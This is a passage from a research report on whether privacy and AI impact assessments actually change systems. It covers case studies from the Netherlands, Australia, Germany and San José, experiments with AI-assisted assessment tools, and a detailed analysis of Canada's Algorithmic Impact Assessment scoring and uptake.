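The same Dutch office also negotiates with Google and Amazon, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. In December 2024, it and SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, published a DPIA of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. The DPIA identified four high risks, according to De Ranitz's *Microsoft Update*. In a letter to the Dutch negotiators, Microsoft committed to giving them information about its responsible AI practices by 4 April 2025, a smaller concession than changing the product.

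*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that by May 2026 a reassessment had found all four risks "mitigated or reduced". Kimmijser works for Microsoft, and a reduced risk may still be serious. Even so, the buyer assessed an AI product, negotiated, and assessed it again. Few deployers under the AI Act will have the bargaining power to do the same.

### Decisions made before the assessment was finished

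*Privacy Impact Assessments as a Control Mechanism for Australian National Security Initiatives* (Clarke 2015, published in a journal in 2016) documents a case in which an Australian department committed itself before its assessors had reported. Clarke also examined 72 measures introduced between 2001 and 2015 that he thought needed a PIA. He applied a five-part test, which included whether the agency had done a PIA and whether it had engaged with advocacy groups. Fifty-seven measures failed every part, and at most three passed all five.

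These numbers mostly concern uptake and process, but one of Clarke's four case studies follows an assessment up to the decision. The Attorney-General's Department was expanding a service that checks identity documents against government records, so that about 17,000 companies could use it. A consultancy finished a PIA in July 2012 and recommended consulting civil society, but the department avoided doing so for several months.

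A second consultancy began another PIA and invited comments in January 2014. The Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group, sent its first comments on 7 February and expected a meeting the following week, but it never took place. The department awarded the contract to build the system in mid-February, and the consultancy apparently delivered its report on 15 May, three months too late to influence the decision to build. The report could still have changed minor details.

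Clarke was a privacy advocate, and he drew on his own records and the foundation's archives. His test also rewarded agencies for engaging with groups like the foundation, so an agency that consulted other people could still score badly. His account is inconsistent in places. He writes in the main text that the department apparently never did any impact analysis of its plan to make telecoms companies retain customers' data, but his appendix lists a PIA report on that subject, which a journalist obtained in 2012. The dates in the identity-checking case are more useful than the totals because they don't depend on his scoring.

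Germany's Covid contact-tracing app followed a similar timetable, although outsiders started much earlier. On 14 April 2020 FIfF, a group of computer professionals, released its own assessment, *Data Protection Impact Assessment for the Corona App* (Bock, Kühne and colleagues, 2020). It covered a decentralised design, in which phones check for risky contacts themselves and no central server collects everyone's contacts. The official DPIA came out on 15 June, a day before the app.

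Germany's choice of a decentralised design is weak evidence that FIfF's assessment had influence, because FIfF listed Germany among the governments that already favoured decentralisation when it announced the assessment. The assessment may still have strengthened the case.

The clearer effect was on the official DPIA. In *Kritik an offizieller Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung für die Corona-Warn-App*, Bock, Kühne and colleagues (2020) argued that an adequate assessment had to cover the servers and other infrastructure as well as the app, because a server can log the address a phone connects from even if the phone protects its owner's identity. In *Analysis and Constructive Criticism of the Official Data Protection Impact Assessment*, Rehak, Kühne and Bock (2022) wrote that the official document had improved immensely, thanks to outside work such as FIfF's assessment and extensive public discussion.

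All three had worked on FIfF's assessment, so they were partly judging their own success. They also credit the public debate, so the separate effect of their assessment cannot be measured. A better DPIA also does not show that anyone changed the app or the servers.

### Changes with another cause

A project can stop soon after an assessment for unrelated reasons. In another of Clarke's cases, the Australian agency Crimtrac planned a national system to read number plates and commissioned a PIA, which was complete by July 2008. The plan then stalled because the government had not provided the money. Privacy campaigners didn't know the project had stopped, and in November 2009 they gave it a mock award for the most invasive technology.

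In San José, California, newspaper coverage, rather than an assessment, may explain the outcome. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether object-recognition software could help enforce parking rules. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove periodically through one district, and companies used the images to train their software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

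The city's privacy office worked with Data & Society, an American research institute, on an AI impact assessment that would let community groups respond to the pilot. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents feared the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. In 2024, while the assessment was still under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story about the pilot. After a public outcry, the city shifted its focus from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety.

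Young and Kneese give much of the credit to the article, which raised many of the same concerns but did more to make the city respond. Their judgement is persuasive because they work for the institute that helped run the assessment, so they had good reason to credit the assessment instead. The assessment still seems to have affected what the city did next, since residents had named road safety as a priority during the sessions. The city had also planned to use residents' feedback before any wider launch, so it might have made the same change later without the article, though there is now no way to find out.

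City staff told Young and Kneese that an assessment held in public, or published sooner, could have answered some of the concerns in the article. It would also have given residents something to cite if the city had ignored them. Young and Kneese suggest that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers and build links with journalists. They acknowledge, however, that assessors often need the organisation's cooperation to see the system at all, and that an organisation may be less open with people who brief the press.

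*Data Protection Impact Assessments in Practice* (Friedewald and colleagues, 2022) reports twelve tests of a DPIA method with start-ups, other companies and public bodies. In their summary, Hansen and colleagues write that DPIAs could support decision-makers and developers. They also list problems, including poor communication within the teams, the resources required and conflicts with business interests.

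The tests used real data processing, but the researchers kept refining the method, so the twelfth organisation did not use quite the same one as the first. Fraunhofer ISI's *Practitioners’ manual helps companies and public authorities conduct data protection impact assessments*, an announcement from the institute that led the project, calls the tests successful and stresses that the method had to be feasible for organisations of different sizes, though a feasible method can still leave the system unchanged.

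### Conditions that recur

Five conditions come up repeatedly in the cases where an assessment seems to have had some influence:

- The assessors have the support of someone who can withhold money, a contract or approval.
- The assessors understand the technology and can examine it for themselves.
- The design is still open, either because nobody has signed a contract or because the supplier can update the product.
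- People outside the project know about it and are able to object.
- Someone checks afterwards whether the promised changes have happened.

The Dutch DPIAs of Microsoft Office come closest to meeting all five conditions. The Department of Homeland Security met several while Kelly was there. The Australian identity-checking service also had assessors, but the department awarded the contract before they reported and engaged little with critics.

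Money and publicity can also change a system without an assessment, as the American passport shows. In the more convincing cases, the assessment provided specific information, but the motive to act on it came from elsewhere. Microsoft's customer learned which data was leaving its computers, and San José learned what residents wanted the cameras to look for. An assessment without such information, like the State Department's, cannot help change a system even when there is pressure to change it.

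The history of environmental impact statements also suggests that outside pressure matters. Bamberger and Mulligan write that many American agencies at first resisted the 1969 law that introduced the statements. Its influence grew after a White House council wrote detailed guidelines and courts began to issue injunctions against agencies that ignored the law. By contrast, nobody had challenged a privacy impact assessment in court by early 2008.

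These cases are too few to test the list of five conditions. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 32 combinations, and the cases cover only a handful. People also chose these cases because something interesting happened, so successes that drew little attention and assessments that were ignored are probably under-represented.

Most of the accounts come from people involved in the events, including a paid assessor, an advocate and critics of an official report. Even Bamberger and Mulligan were not entirely detached, since one of them had a freedom of information request pending for the State Department's test results. Iwaya and colleagues classify both the German critique and a 2012 work by the pair as opinion papers. The most useful addition would be a project that met all five conditions and still went ahead unchanged, because the present cases don't show how often that happens.

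## Controlled experiments with assessment tools

Experiments can supply the comparison group that the case studies lack. If researchers randomly assign enough people to groups, the groups should differ only in the treatment. Since 2023 several teams have tested tools for assessing AI systems, some in proper experiments and some in looser studies. They found some large effects, mostly on how many harms people think of in a session of an hour or two.

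### Thinking of more harms

The Farsight tool uses a language model to suggest who might use an AI feature, who else it might affect, and how it might harm them. *Farsight* (2024) reports a test with 42 Google staff, mostly software engineers and product managers. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser, without help. They then worked on a different AI feature with one of three aids, assigned at random: Farsight, a cut-down version of it, or a document that combined two existing guides to AI harms. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

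People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the cut-down version listed 3.0 more. People who had used the document listed slightly fewer. The researchers calculated effect sizes of 1.2 and 1.3 for the two gains, using Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation), where anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. One participant also reported moving from "protecting the AI company" to thinking about the people who would use the product, which many privacy assessors never do.

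It is less clear whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid each person had used. Average scores did not differ significantly between the aids, but the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

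*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) mainly tested a similar tool's output, not its effect on assessors. Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 wrote 4,113 descriptions of harm for five AI systems, and the researchers judged only 7% of them meaningless. Together, the two sources covered more kinds of harm than either did alone, partly because the combined list was about twice as long. Nine experts then brainstormed harms before seeing the tool's list, and all nine found sensible harms on it that they thought they would have missed. They might have thought of some of these with another half hour, but the study had no comparison group that was given the extra time.

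Real assessments are often team efforts. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people, half of them with an AI assistant. Teams in six workshops assessed a chatbot companion, and teams in the other four assessed a system for allocating donor kidneys. They listed each system's benefits and risks, and ways to reduce the risks.

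| System assessed | Ideas with AI | Ideas without AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 242 | 163 | 48% |
| Kidney allocation | 138 | 98 | 41% |

Govers and colleagues report the second increase as 22%, but the counts in their results give 41%. For the chatbot, outside raters also scored the AI-assisted ideas higher on six of eight measures. For example, the plausibility of the proposed safeguards averaged 3.94 out of 5 with AI and 3.31 without. For kidney allocation, there were few differences. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1 in mid-2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so a newer assistant may not be as weak on a specialist subject.

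The small number of teams is a bigger problem. The chatbot result comes from comparing three teams with three others, and the kidney result from comparing two with two. One member who knows a lot about the subject can improve every idea a team produces, so 242 ideas from three teams are much weaker evidence than 242 ideas from 242 people. Govers and colleagues describe a statistical model that accounts for the brainstorming method but not the team.

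People who assessed the chatbot with AI help also felt less anxious about it and were more comfortable recommending it to friends and family (2.74 out of 5, against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could equally be a warning, because a good assessment of a bad product should make people uneasy. One participant noticed that teammates who were short of time became "less critical of what the tool said".

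### People who would rather not do it

Volunteers for a study of AI harms probably care about the subject more than most of their colleagues do. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) sought out less interested staff, observing about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. Staff there largely ignored the assessment templates. One developer said she would use them only if she had to, and another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

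The researchers then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI. Some read ordinary stories about AI harms, while others read vivid ones that a language model wrote to be severe, surprising and relevant to their work. In one vivid story, maintenance software detects that few people use the accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs, leaving a disabled employee trapped for hours. Readers of the vivid stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories of harm.

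This matters for compulsory assessment because a legal duty brings in people who wouldn't have volunteered. The result suggests that their attention depends partly on the material they get, though 29 people is a small sample. Vivid stories might also draw attention away from common, dull harms, such as needless knocks on the door, and towards dramatic ones.

### Better assessments on paper

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to ordinary privacy work, reported in *Privy*. They randomly assigned 24 people who build AI products, none of them privacy experts, to do a PIA in one of two ways. Half used a tool that used a language model to suggest risks and generate questions about safeguards. The other half used a worksheet with the same steps and no AI. Each person had 40 minutes to choose three privacy risks in an invented product, such as an assistant that summarises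 meetings, and to propose safeguards. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which method had produced them.

| Experts' average rating, from 1 to 6 | With AI suggestions | Worksheet only |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the risks | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Severity of the risks | 5.46 | 4.49 |

The gaps are about 0.85 and 1.0 standard deviations of the ratings. The experts also thought the AI-assisted safeguards were more effective and more appropriate. But because the product didn't exist, they could judge only whether a risk was plausible for a meeting assistant, not whether a report described the product accurately.

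Everyone in this experiment did a PIA, so it can't show what a PIA adds. In a scoping review of the literature up to November 2023, Iwaya and colleagues found no trial of PIAs, and none of the later experiments described here compares projects with and without a PIA.

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested forms that organisations have used. In an 80-minute class, 38 students worked in teams on an imagined video chatbot and filled in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a similar American government form or Microsoft's template. Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Johnson and Heidari did no significance tests. They also had no group without a form, so an hour of talking about AI with classmates might have had the same effect.

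The differences between the forms are harder to explain that way. Microsoft's template asked directly about stereotyping, and five students who used it, and nobody else, named stereotyping as a top concern afterwards. Only the American form asked about people under 18, and several students who used it worried about children. If a compulsory form leaves out a harm, every department that uses the form may overlook that harm.

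### Reading a finished assessment

An assessment can also fail because the decision-maker doesn't understand it. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a short visual summary, the card, against a full report with 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each person used the card for one supermarket system and the report for another, and wrote an email for or against each one. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park.

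Emails written from the card scored an average of 3.33 out of 5, compared with 2.12 for those written from the report. Compliance experts took about seven and a half minutes with the card and ten with the report. Among members of the public, 70% preferred the card.

Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which format each writer had used. Their scoring guide gave higher marks to emails that covered risks and safeguards. The card sets these out side by side, so it gave writers what they needed for a high score. The experiment shows that people can argue more easily from a card, but not that they reach better decisions, because the researchers let each writer choose for or against the system and did not mark the choice as right or wrong.

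In an earlier project, the same group developed a report template with 20 practitioners and compliance experts (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024, *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*). They then asked 13 people to compare a completed example with a more conventional report. The participants found the new report more complete and broader in scope. This is useful feedback on the document, but the study did not test the effects of using it.

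### From a longer list to a changed system

Counts of harms and expert ratings measure parts of an assessment's quality. Speed and ease of use affect how much time and effort it takes, and perhaps whether busy people will do it at all. None of these measures whether an assessment influences a product, since most of the experiments had no real product to change. We can learn even less from them about outcomes, because an imaginary meeting assistant can't cause real harms such as leaked conversations.

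The participants also had different incentives from someone under a legal duty. The Farsight researchers asked people to list as many harms as possible and paid them for their time. An official who fills in a compulsory form may prefer to find few harms, because each serious one can add work or delay the launch. If the council's official gets 40 suggested harms after the meter contract is signed, the easiest response is to mark most of them "low". One expert interviewed by Buçinca and colleagues foresaw a milder version of this problem, in which a team spends its time sorting through a long list for harms it can act on.

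A better list might still lead to a better system. Researchers could test this by giving such a tool to a randomly chosen half of an organisation's real project teams and following the designs until launch. That would measure the tool's influence, but testing the effect of the legal duty would require a comparison with projects that are not subject to it.

### Testing the duty itself

A government unwilling to exempt anyone permanently could introduce the duty in stages, drawing lots to decide which councils must start assessing their projects this year and which next year. During the first year, researchers would collect the first and final designs of projects in both groups. People who didn't know which group a project belonged to would then judge whether its design had changed in a way that reduced risk.

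Researchers could also compare systems that score just above and just below the cut-offs between the four impact levels in Canada's questionnaire, a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose one cut-off is at 50%. A system that scores 49% is probably much like one that scores 51%, but the second must meet stricter requirements. If departments alter many more of the systems just above the cut-off than just below it, the stricter requirements are the likely reason.

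Departments on both sides of the line have completed the questionnaire, so the comparison would measure the effect of the extra requirements, not the assessment. Researchers would also have to leave out changes that the higher level directly requires, or they would only be measuring compliance. The EU institutions' short forms come closer to testing the assessment, because a project below the threshold doesn't get a DPIA. But a two-point threshold is too coarse, since a project with one point may be quite different from a project with two.

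The method also fails if officials can choose which side of the cut-off their system falls on. One of the students who used the Canadian form wanted to see which other answers would have produced a lower score. An official might want to know this to avoid stricter requirements, and an unusual number of systems just below a cut-off would be a sign of such manipulation. Researchers should also use the score from the start of the design phase. If the stricter requirements lead a department to make its system safer and the score falls from 52% to 48%, using the final score would wrongly count that system among those subject to the lighter requirements.

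How many projects would such a test need? Suppose organisations alter 30% of projects without the duty and 50% with it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power of the test) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups, the number of projects in each is

*n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

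Here p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.5 and p is their average, 0.4. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets comes to about 1.93, and its square is 3.72. Dividing that by 0.04 gives 93 projects in each group, or 186 in total. Detecting smaller or rarer effects takes many more projects.

| Change to detect | Projects in each group |
|---|---|
| Share of projects altered rises from 30% to 50% | 93 |
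| Share of projects altered rises from 30% to 40% | 356 |
| Share of projects that cause serious harm falls from 4% to 2% | 1,141 |

These figures are correct only if projects are independent, but projects in the same department share managers and habits. If each department contributes ten projects and the correlation between projects in the same department is 0.05, researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45. Each group then needs 135 projects instead of 93.

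The comparison around a cut-off needs a much larger pool, because researchers can use only the systems that score near it. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and researchers use those within five points of one cut-off, they can use a tenth of all systems. To get 186 systems, they would need about 1,860 assessments, far more than Canadian departments have published. Combining all three cut-offs would reduce that to about 620, but would mix the effects of three different sets of requirements. In a staged introduction, researchers could use every project in both groups, so a government that drew lots could get an answer from a few hundred projects.

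## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment since 2019

Canada has the longest record of any country with a compulsory AI assessment, though it did not choose at random which departments had to start first. Every published Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) contains a score, so outsiders can see how a department rated its own system. The duty comes from a directive of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls federal spending, not from an act of Parliament. Canada's PIAs started the same way in 2002.

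### How the score works

Suppose a federal department wants software that rates farmers' grant applications and automatically rejects the weakest. Before building it, a team answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and each answer earns points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the scheme, lists the maximum points for each area on a page dated May 2026. The last column of the table is invented.

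| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Grant software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 25 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The grant software scores 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Scores up to 25% put a system at Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% at Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% at Level III, and higher scores at Level IV (very high).

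The mitigation questions can lower that result. They are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures such as data checks, audit trails and privacy safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, which means 62, may deduct 15% from its risk score. For the grant software, the sum is

*0.85 × 90 = 76.5 points, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%*

This moves it to Level II.

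A department gets the 15% deduction if it earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, and no deduction otherwise. A team with 61 points therefore has a strong reason to find one more, but raising a score from 30 to 40 gains nothing. Some points are for things that departments have to do anyway, such as giving people a way to challenge a decision.

Safeguards can lower a system's level only if its risk score is slightly above a cut-off. A system that scores between 51% and about 59% can drop from Level III to Level II, and one that scores between 76% and about 88% can drop from Level IV to Level III. A system that scores 90% stays at Level IV however many safeguards it has.

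Adding up the scores from each area can also hide a serious harm. A system that scored the maximum for both decision and impact, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, which is only 36%, or Level II. No real system would score like that, because important decisions about people usually involve sensitive data. But the data questions are worth slightly more points than the impact questions, so a system that does serious harm with simple data may rank below a fairly harmless one that uses complicated personal records.

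### What a lower level removes

Appendix C of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the duties for each level. The main differences between levels in the 2023 version are below.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | Human | Human |
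| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Plan for system failure | None | None | Required | Required |
| Public notice | None | Plain notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |

When the grant software drops from Level III to Level II, the department may let it reject farmers without a person making the final decision. The deputy head, the department's top civil servant, no longer has to approve the software. The department can also skip the training courses, the plan for system failure and the public description of how the software works. It must still involve an outside expert, notify applicants and give every rejected farmer an explanation. It must also do a Gender-based Analysis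 Plus, a study of how the system affects people of different sexes, ages, ethnic groups and other characteristics.

A department can therefore swap one kind of safeguard for another that serves a different purpose. It might earn its 62 points with clean data, secure storage and meetings with farming groups. An experienced official might notice that the software has misread an application from an unusual farm, but these measures won't reveal the mistake.

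The official might not notice either. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies warn in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* about automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective. An official who has 200 scores to confirm in a morning will probably confirm most of them. Losing the deputy head's approval may matter more, because assessments seem to have the most influence when someone can refuse. The 2023 text required no approval at Level II.

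The deduction is defensible because departments would have less reason to plan safeguards early if mitigation never lowered a system's impact level. A fairer design would reduce the score gradually and still require a human decision for any system whose original risk score was above 50%.

### Unknown answers and outside checks

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but incautious for risk questions, where the lowest score means the lowest risk.

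Suppose the grant department bought its model from a supplier that won't describe the training data, so the department can't answer questions worth six points. The model's risk score falls from 90 to 84, just under 50% of the maximum, and it drops to Level II even though the department has added no safeguards. If unknown risks received the highest score instead, the department would have a reason to press the supplier for answers.

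Departments score their own systems. They must be ready to produce evidence on request, but the main outside check is peer review. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at Levels II, III and IV need a peer review, and the department selects the reviewers. Under the 2023 directive, these could be government experts, academics, researchers at non-governmental organisations or a paid contractor. A contractor who hopes for more work has the same reason to be lenient as a consultant who writes privacy impact assessments.

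Level I systems need no reviewer, so a department that underestimates a system's risks enough to rate it Level I also avoids the person most likely to notice the mistake. The mistake can be honest, since an official who has never met anyone harmed by a late grant may sincerely rate the impact as minor.

A department must publish the final AIA on the government's open data website, in English and French, before the system goes live, which is a stronger check than most PIAs get. It must also review the AIA on a schedule and update it when the system's functions or scope change. Regular maintenance, security patches and retraining that leaves the model's abilities much the same don't trigger a new assessment.

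The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance. Bitar and colleagues describe possible consequences for non-compliance, from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on what an institution may do. They report that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. Departments may have complied, or nobody may have been looking for violations. The 2023 directive made the Chief Information Officer responsible for guidance, the questionnaire and communication, but did not mention monitoring.

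Departments don't have to involve the Secretariat's specialists. Kaye (2024) interviewed two of them, Deshaies and Hall, for *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group. Deshaies thought that departments produce stronger assessments when they work with his team.

### From one published assessment to at least 25

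Uptake was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early trade press article, cited a Globe and Mail report that only the Treasury Board had submitted an AIA. The Treasury Board replied that departments were responsible for publishing their results and that more would follow.

The number of published assessments had risen to five by the third review, which ran in 2022 and 2023. Bitar and colleagues gave three reasons for the low number: the directive applied only to systems that departments had developed or bought after 1 April 2020, many departments had moved staff to the Covid response, and some may not have known about the directive. They expected the number to rise, and Kaye counted 22 in August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

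Departments have added several AIAs to the website since then. The border agency released one for its Remote Reporting programme in November 2024, according to the Open Government Portal. The employment department released one in June 2025 on inspections of employers who hire temporary foreign workers, and the immigration department released one in August 2025 on facial recognition for passports. If departments haven't withdrawn any, the website has at least 25.

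The number of AIAs can rise without departments complying more often. If they introduced ten eligible systems in 2021 and assessed five, then introduced forty in 2024 and assessed twenty, the number of AIAs would quadruple while the compliance rate stayed at 50%. Canada's privacy auditors had the same problem in 2007, when most departments kept no adequate list of projects that needed a PIA.

Published AIAs are concentrated in the immigration department. The directive covers about 97 institutions, but as of 2024 the others had published only about a dozen AIAs between them. Immigration makes a very large number of decisions about individuals, so it probably has more eligible systems than most departments. Lawyers also read what it publishes.

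Kaye does not break the 22 assessments down by level. Researchers could do this, because departments publish AIAs in a machine-readable format as well as in PDF. They could also count how many systems reached a lower level only because of the 15% deduction.

### Why the AI register lists so many more systems

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first federal AI register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 organisations. There are only about 25 AIAs, which might suggest that departments skipped the assessment for 94% of their AI.

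That would greatly overstate the gap. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system needs an AIA only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- A department that the directive covers uses it. The tax agency, for example, is exempt because of its own founding law.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly changed it since.
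- It makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgement and doesn't just apply a fixed rule, such as a minimum age in a regulation.
- It is in use and affects real people. A pilot counts if its results contribute to decisions about them.

National security systems are also outside the directive, though the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as much of it as they safely can.

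Software that summarises a benefit claim for an official needs an AIA, even if the official makes the decision, but a chatbot that directs people to the right government web page does not. The register includes both systems that need an AIA and systems that don't. AgPal Chat, which finds information about farming programmes, is probably exempt. The tax agency's system for spotting fraudulent transactions is exempt because the agency itself is exempt. The employment department seems to have published an AIA for its tool that finds insurance claims that don't need recalculating.

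Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but that figure can't show how many are exempt. A system used only by immigration officers is internal, even if it affects who gets a visa. The directive also covers federal employees, so a tool that sorts job applications for a personnel office can need an AIA even if the public never sees it.

The use of personal information is a better rough guide to which systems need an AIA. About 88 of the 409 systems use it, and the data used by another 100 is unspecified. If 39% of these two groups are in production, as in the whole register, between 34 and 73 systems in production use personal information. Some of these will be exempt because of their age or for another reason. Some systems that don't use personal information may still need an AIA because they help make decisions about businesses.

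On these assumptions, the number of AI systems that need an AIA could be close to the number of published AIAs, or perhaps two or three times as high. The gap is probably dozens of systems at most. The estimate leaves out rule-based software that people wouldn't call AI, which the directive covers and the register may omit. It also leaves out the 44% of registered systems still in development, for which departments should already have done the first AIA but don't have to publish anything yet.

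It is hard to judge whether even a single system, such as the border agency's SSAName3, needs an AIA. SSAName3 searches for approximate matches across several datasets to flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The Secretariat's guide lists this kind of "fuzzy matching" for an officer as an example of what the directive covers. But whether SSAName3 needs an AIA also depends on when the agency acquired or last changed it, and on whether it counts as a national security system.

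Readers could answer such questions if the register had one more column. The fields that Das and colleagues list include the vendor, the data sources and the system's status, but not an AIA or an impact level. If departments had to link to the AIA or state why the system didn't need one, anyone could quickly count the missing AIAs.

### The quality of the assessments

The evidence on the quality of AIAs comes mainly from the officials who run the scheme. Deshaies told Kaye that the AIAs had improved over five years but were still uneven. IT departments often led the early ones, and he suggested that computer specialists may not know enough about law or human rights to complete an assessment alone. Hall said that the immigration department's AIAs improved when staff from more fields took part.

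Both explanations are plausible. Officials have little to gain from admitting that some AIAs are poor, but they have an interest in reporting that their scheme has improved. An outside reviewer could check whether the AIAs have improved by scoring early and late ones without knowing their dates, though frequent changes to the questionnaire might reveal the dates.

The form limits how much a reader can learn. According to Research Money, McKelvey described two criticisms: that a questionnaire may be a weak instrument for evaluation, and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. When a department chooses "moderate impact" from a menu, a reader can't tell how much thought went into the choice. The text boxes are more revealing, because a team can't describe the effect of a wrongly refused permit without thinking about one.

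The AI register describes risk even less well. Das and colleagues coded its entries by theme and found that many present a system as accurate or efficient without mentioning errors. Entries rarely explain how departments train staff to interpret the results or when an official should overrule them. The coding involved judgement, and the team did not measure how consistently different people would code the same entries. But anyone can check the omissions by reading the register.

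The AIA covers much of what the register omits, including wrong or irreversible decisions, audit trails, consultation and bias. The public has brief register entries on hundreds of systems and fuller assessments of a few dozen. People affected by a system without a published AIA may have only its register entry to consult.

### Changes to systems and effects on people

One advantage of the AIA over a PIA is that its score triggers specific duties, whereas a manager can ignore a PIA's recommendations. If the grant software is rated Level III and the department adds a human decision-maker only because of that rating, the assessment has changed the system.

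The published AIAs don't show how often this happens. Researchers could compare a department's first questionnaire with its second, but departments have to publish only the second. If the grant department reduced its score from 53% to 45% by redesigning the software, readers would see only the 45%. They would see the same figure if the department had planned a Level II system from the start, or if someone had gone back over the answers looking for ways to lower the score. Departments could publish both versions at almost no cost.

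Because older systems are exempt, researchers could also compare the safeguards on similar tools that departments bought just before and just after April 2020. This evidence would be rough, because technology was changing quickly and the pandemic had just begun. The exemption may also discourage departments from replacing outdated systems with better ones, since keeping the old system avoids an AIA.

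Kaye reports no system that a department changed or abandoned because of its AIA. The best example of a practical effect is from outside the government. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, represents people whose applications pass through the immigration department's automated tools, and the department's AIAs are the main public source of information about those tools for him and his clients.

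In March 2024 Tao found that the department had published an AIA for a tool that sorts applications to its international youth work programme, and had included the Gender-based Analysis Plus. He and other lawyers had asked for such documents before, with little success. This one helped them discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. Tao, who had criticised the AIA process, called the disclosure "unheard of".

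A lawyer who knows that country of origin affects the sorting can ask whether it counted against a client. Kaye mentions no case won this way, though, and the useful details came from an attachment. The 2023 directive required departments to complete the analysis for systems at Level II and above, but not to publish it. The immigration department may publish its analyses routinely, since the Open Government Portal tags its 2025 passport assessment with both "GBA Plus" and "Peer Review".

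Das and colleagues argue that registers like Canada's risk offering "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see a system exists but can't challenge what it does. Tao's experience qualifies this criticism, because a detailed AIA can help with a challenge if someone with legal training has the time to read it. But an applicant abroad without a lawyer will probably never know that the AIA exists.

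There is less evidence on outcomes. The directive requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently each system meets the programme's objectives. A department might satisfy that rule by reporting that the grant software cut waiting times by a third, without disclosing how many eligible farmers the software rejected. Guidance on this reporting was still "upcoming" during the consultation that ended in January 2025, almost six years after the directive took effect, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's web page on the fourth review, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

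### Revising the rules in public

The government tells its critics that the AIA is a work in progress and that it revises the tool publicly. The record supports this, as the Secretariat has reviewed the directive four times, consulted outsiders and published its proposed wording. It also releases the questionnaire under an open licence, so other governments can copy it.

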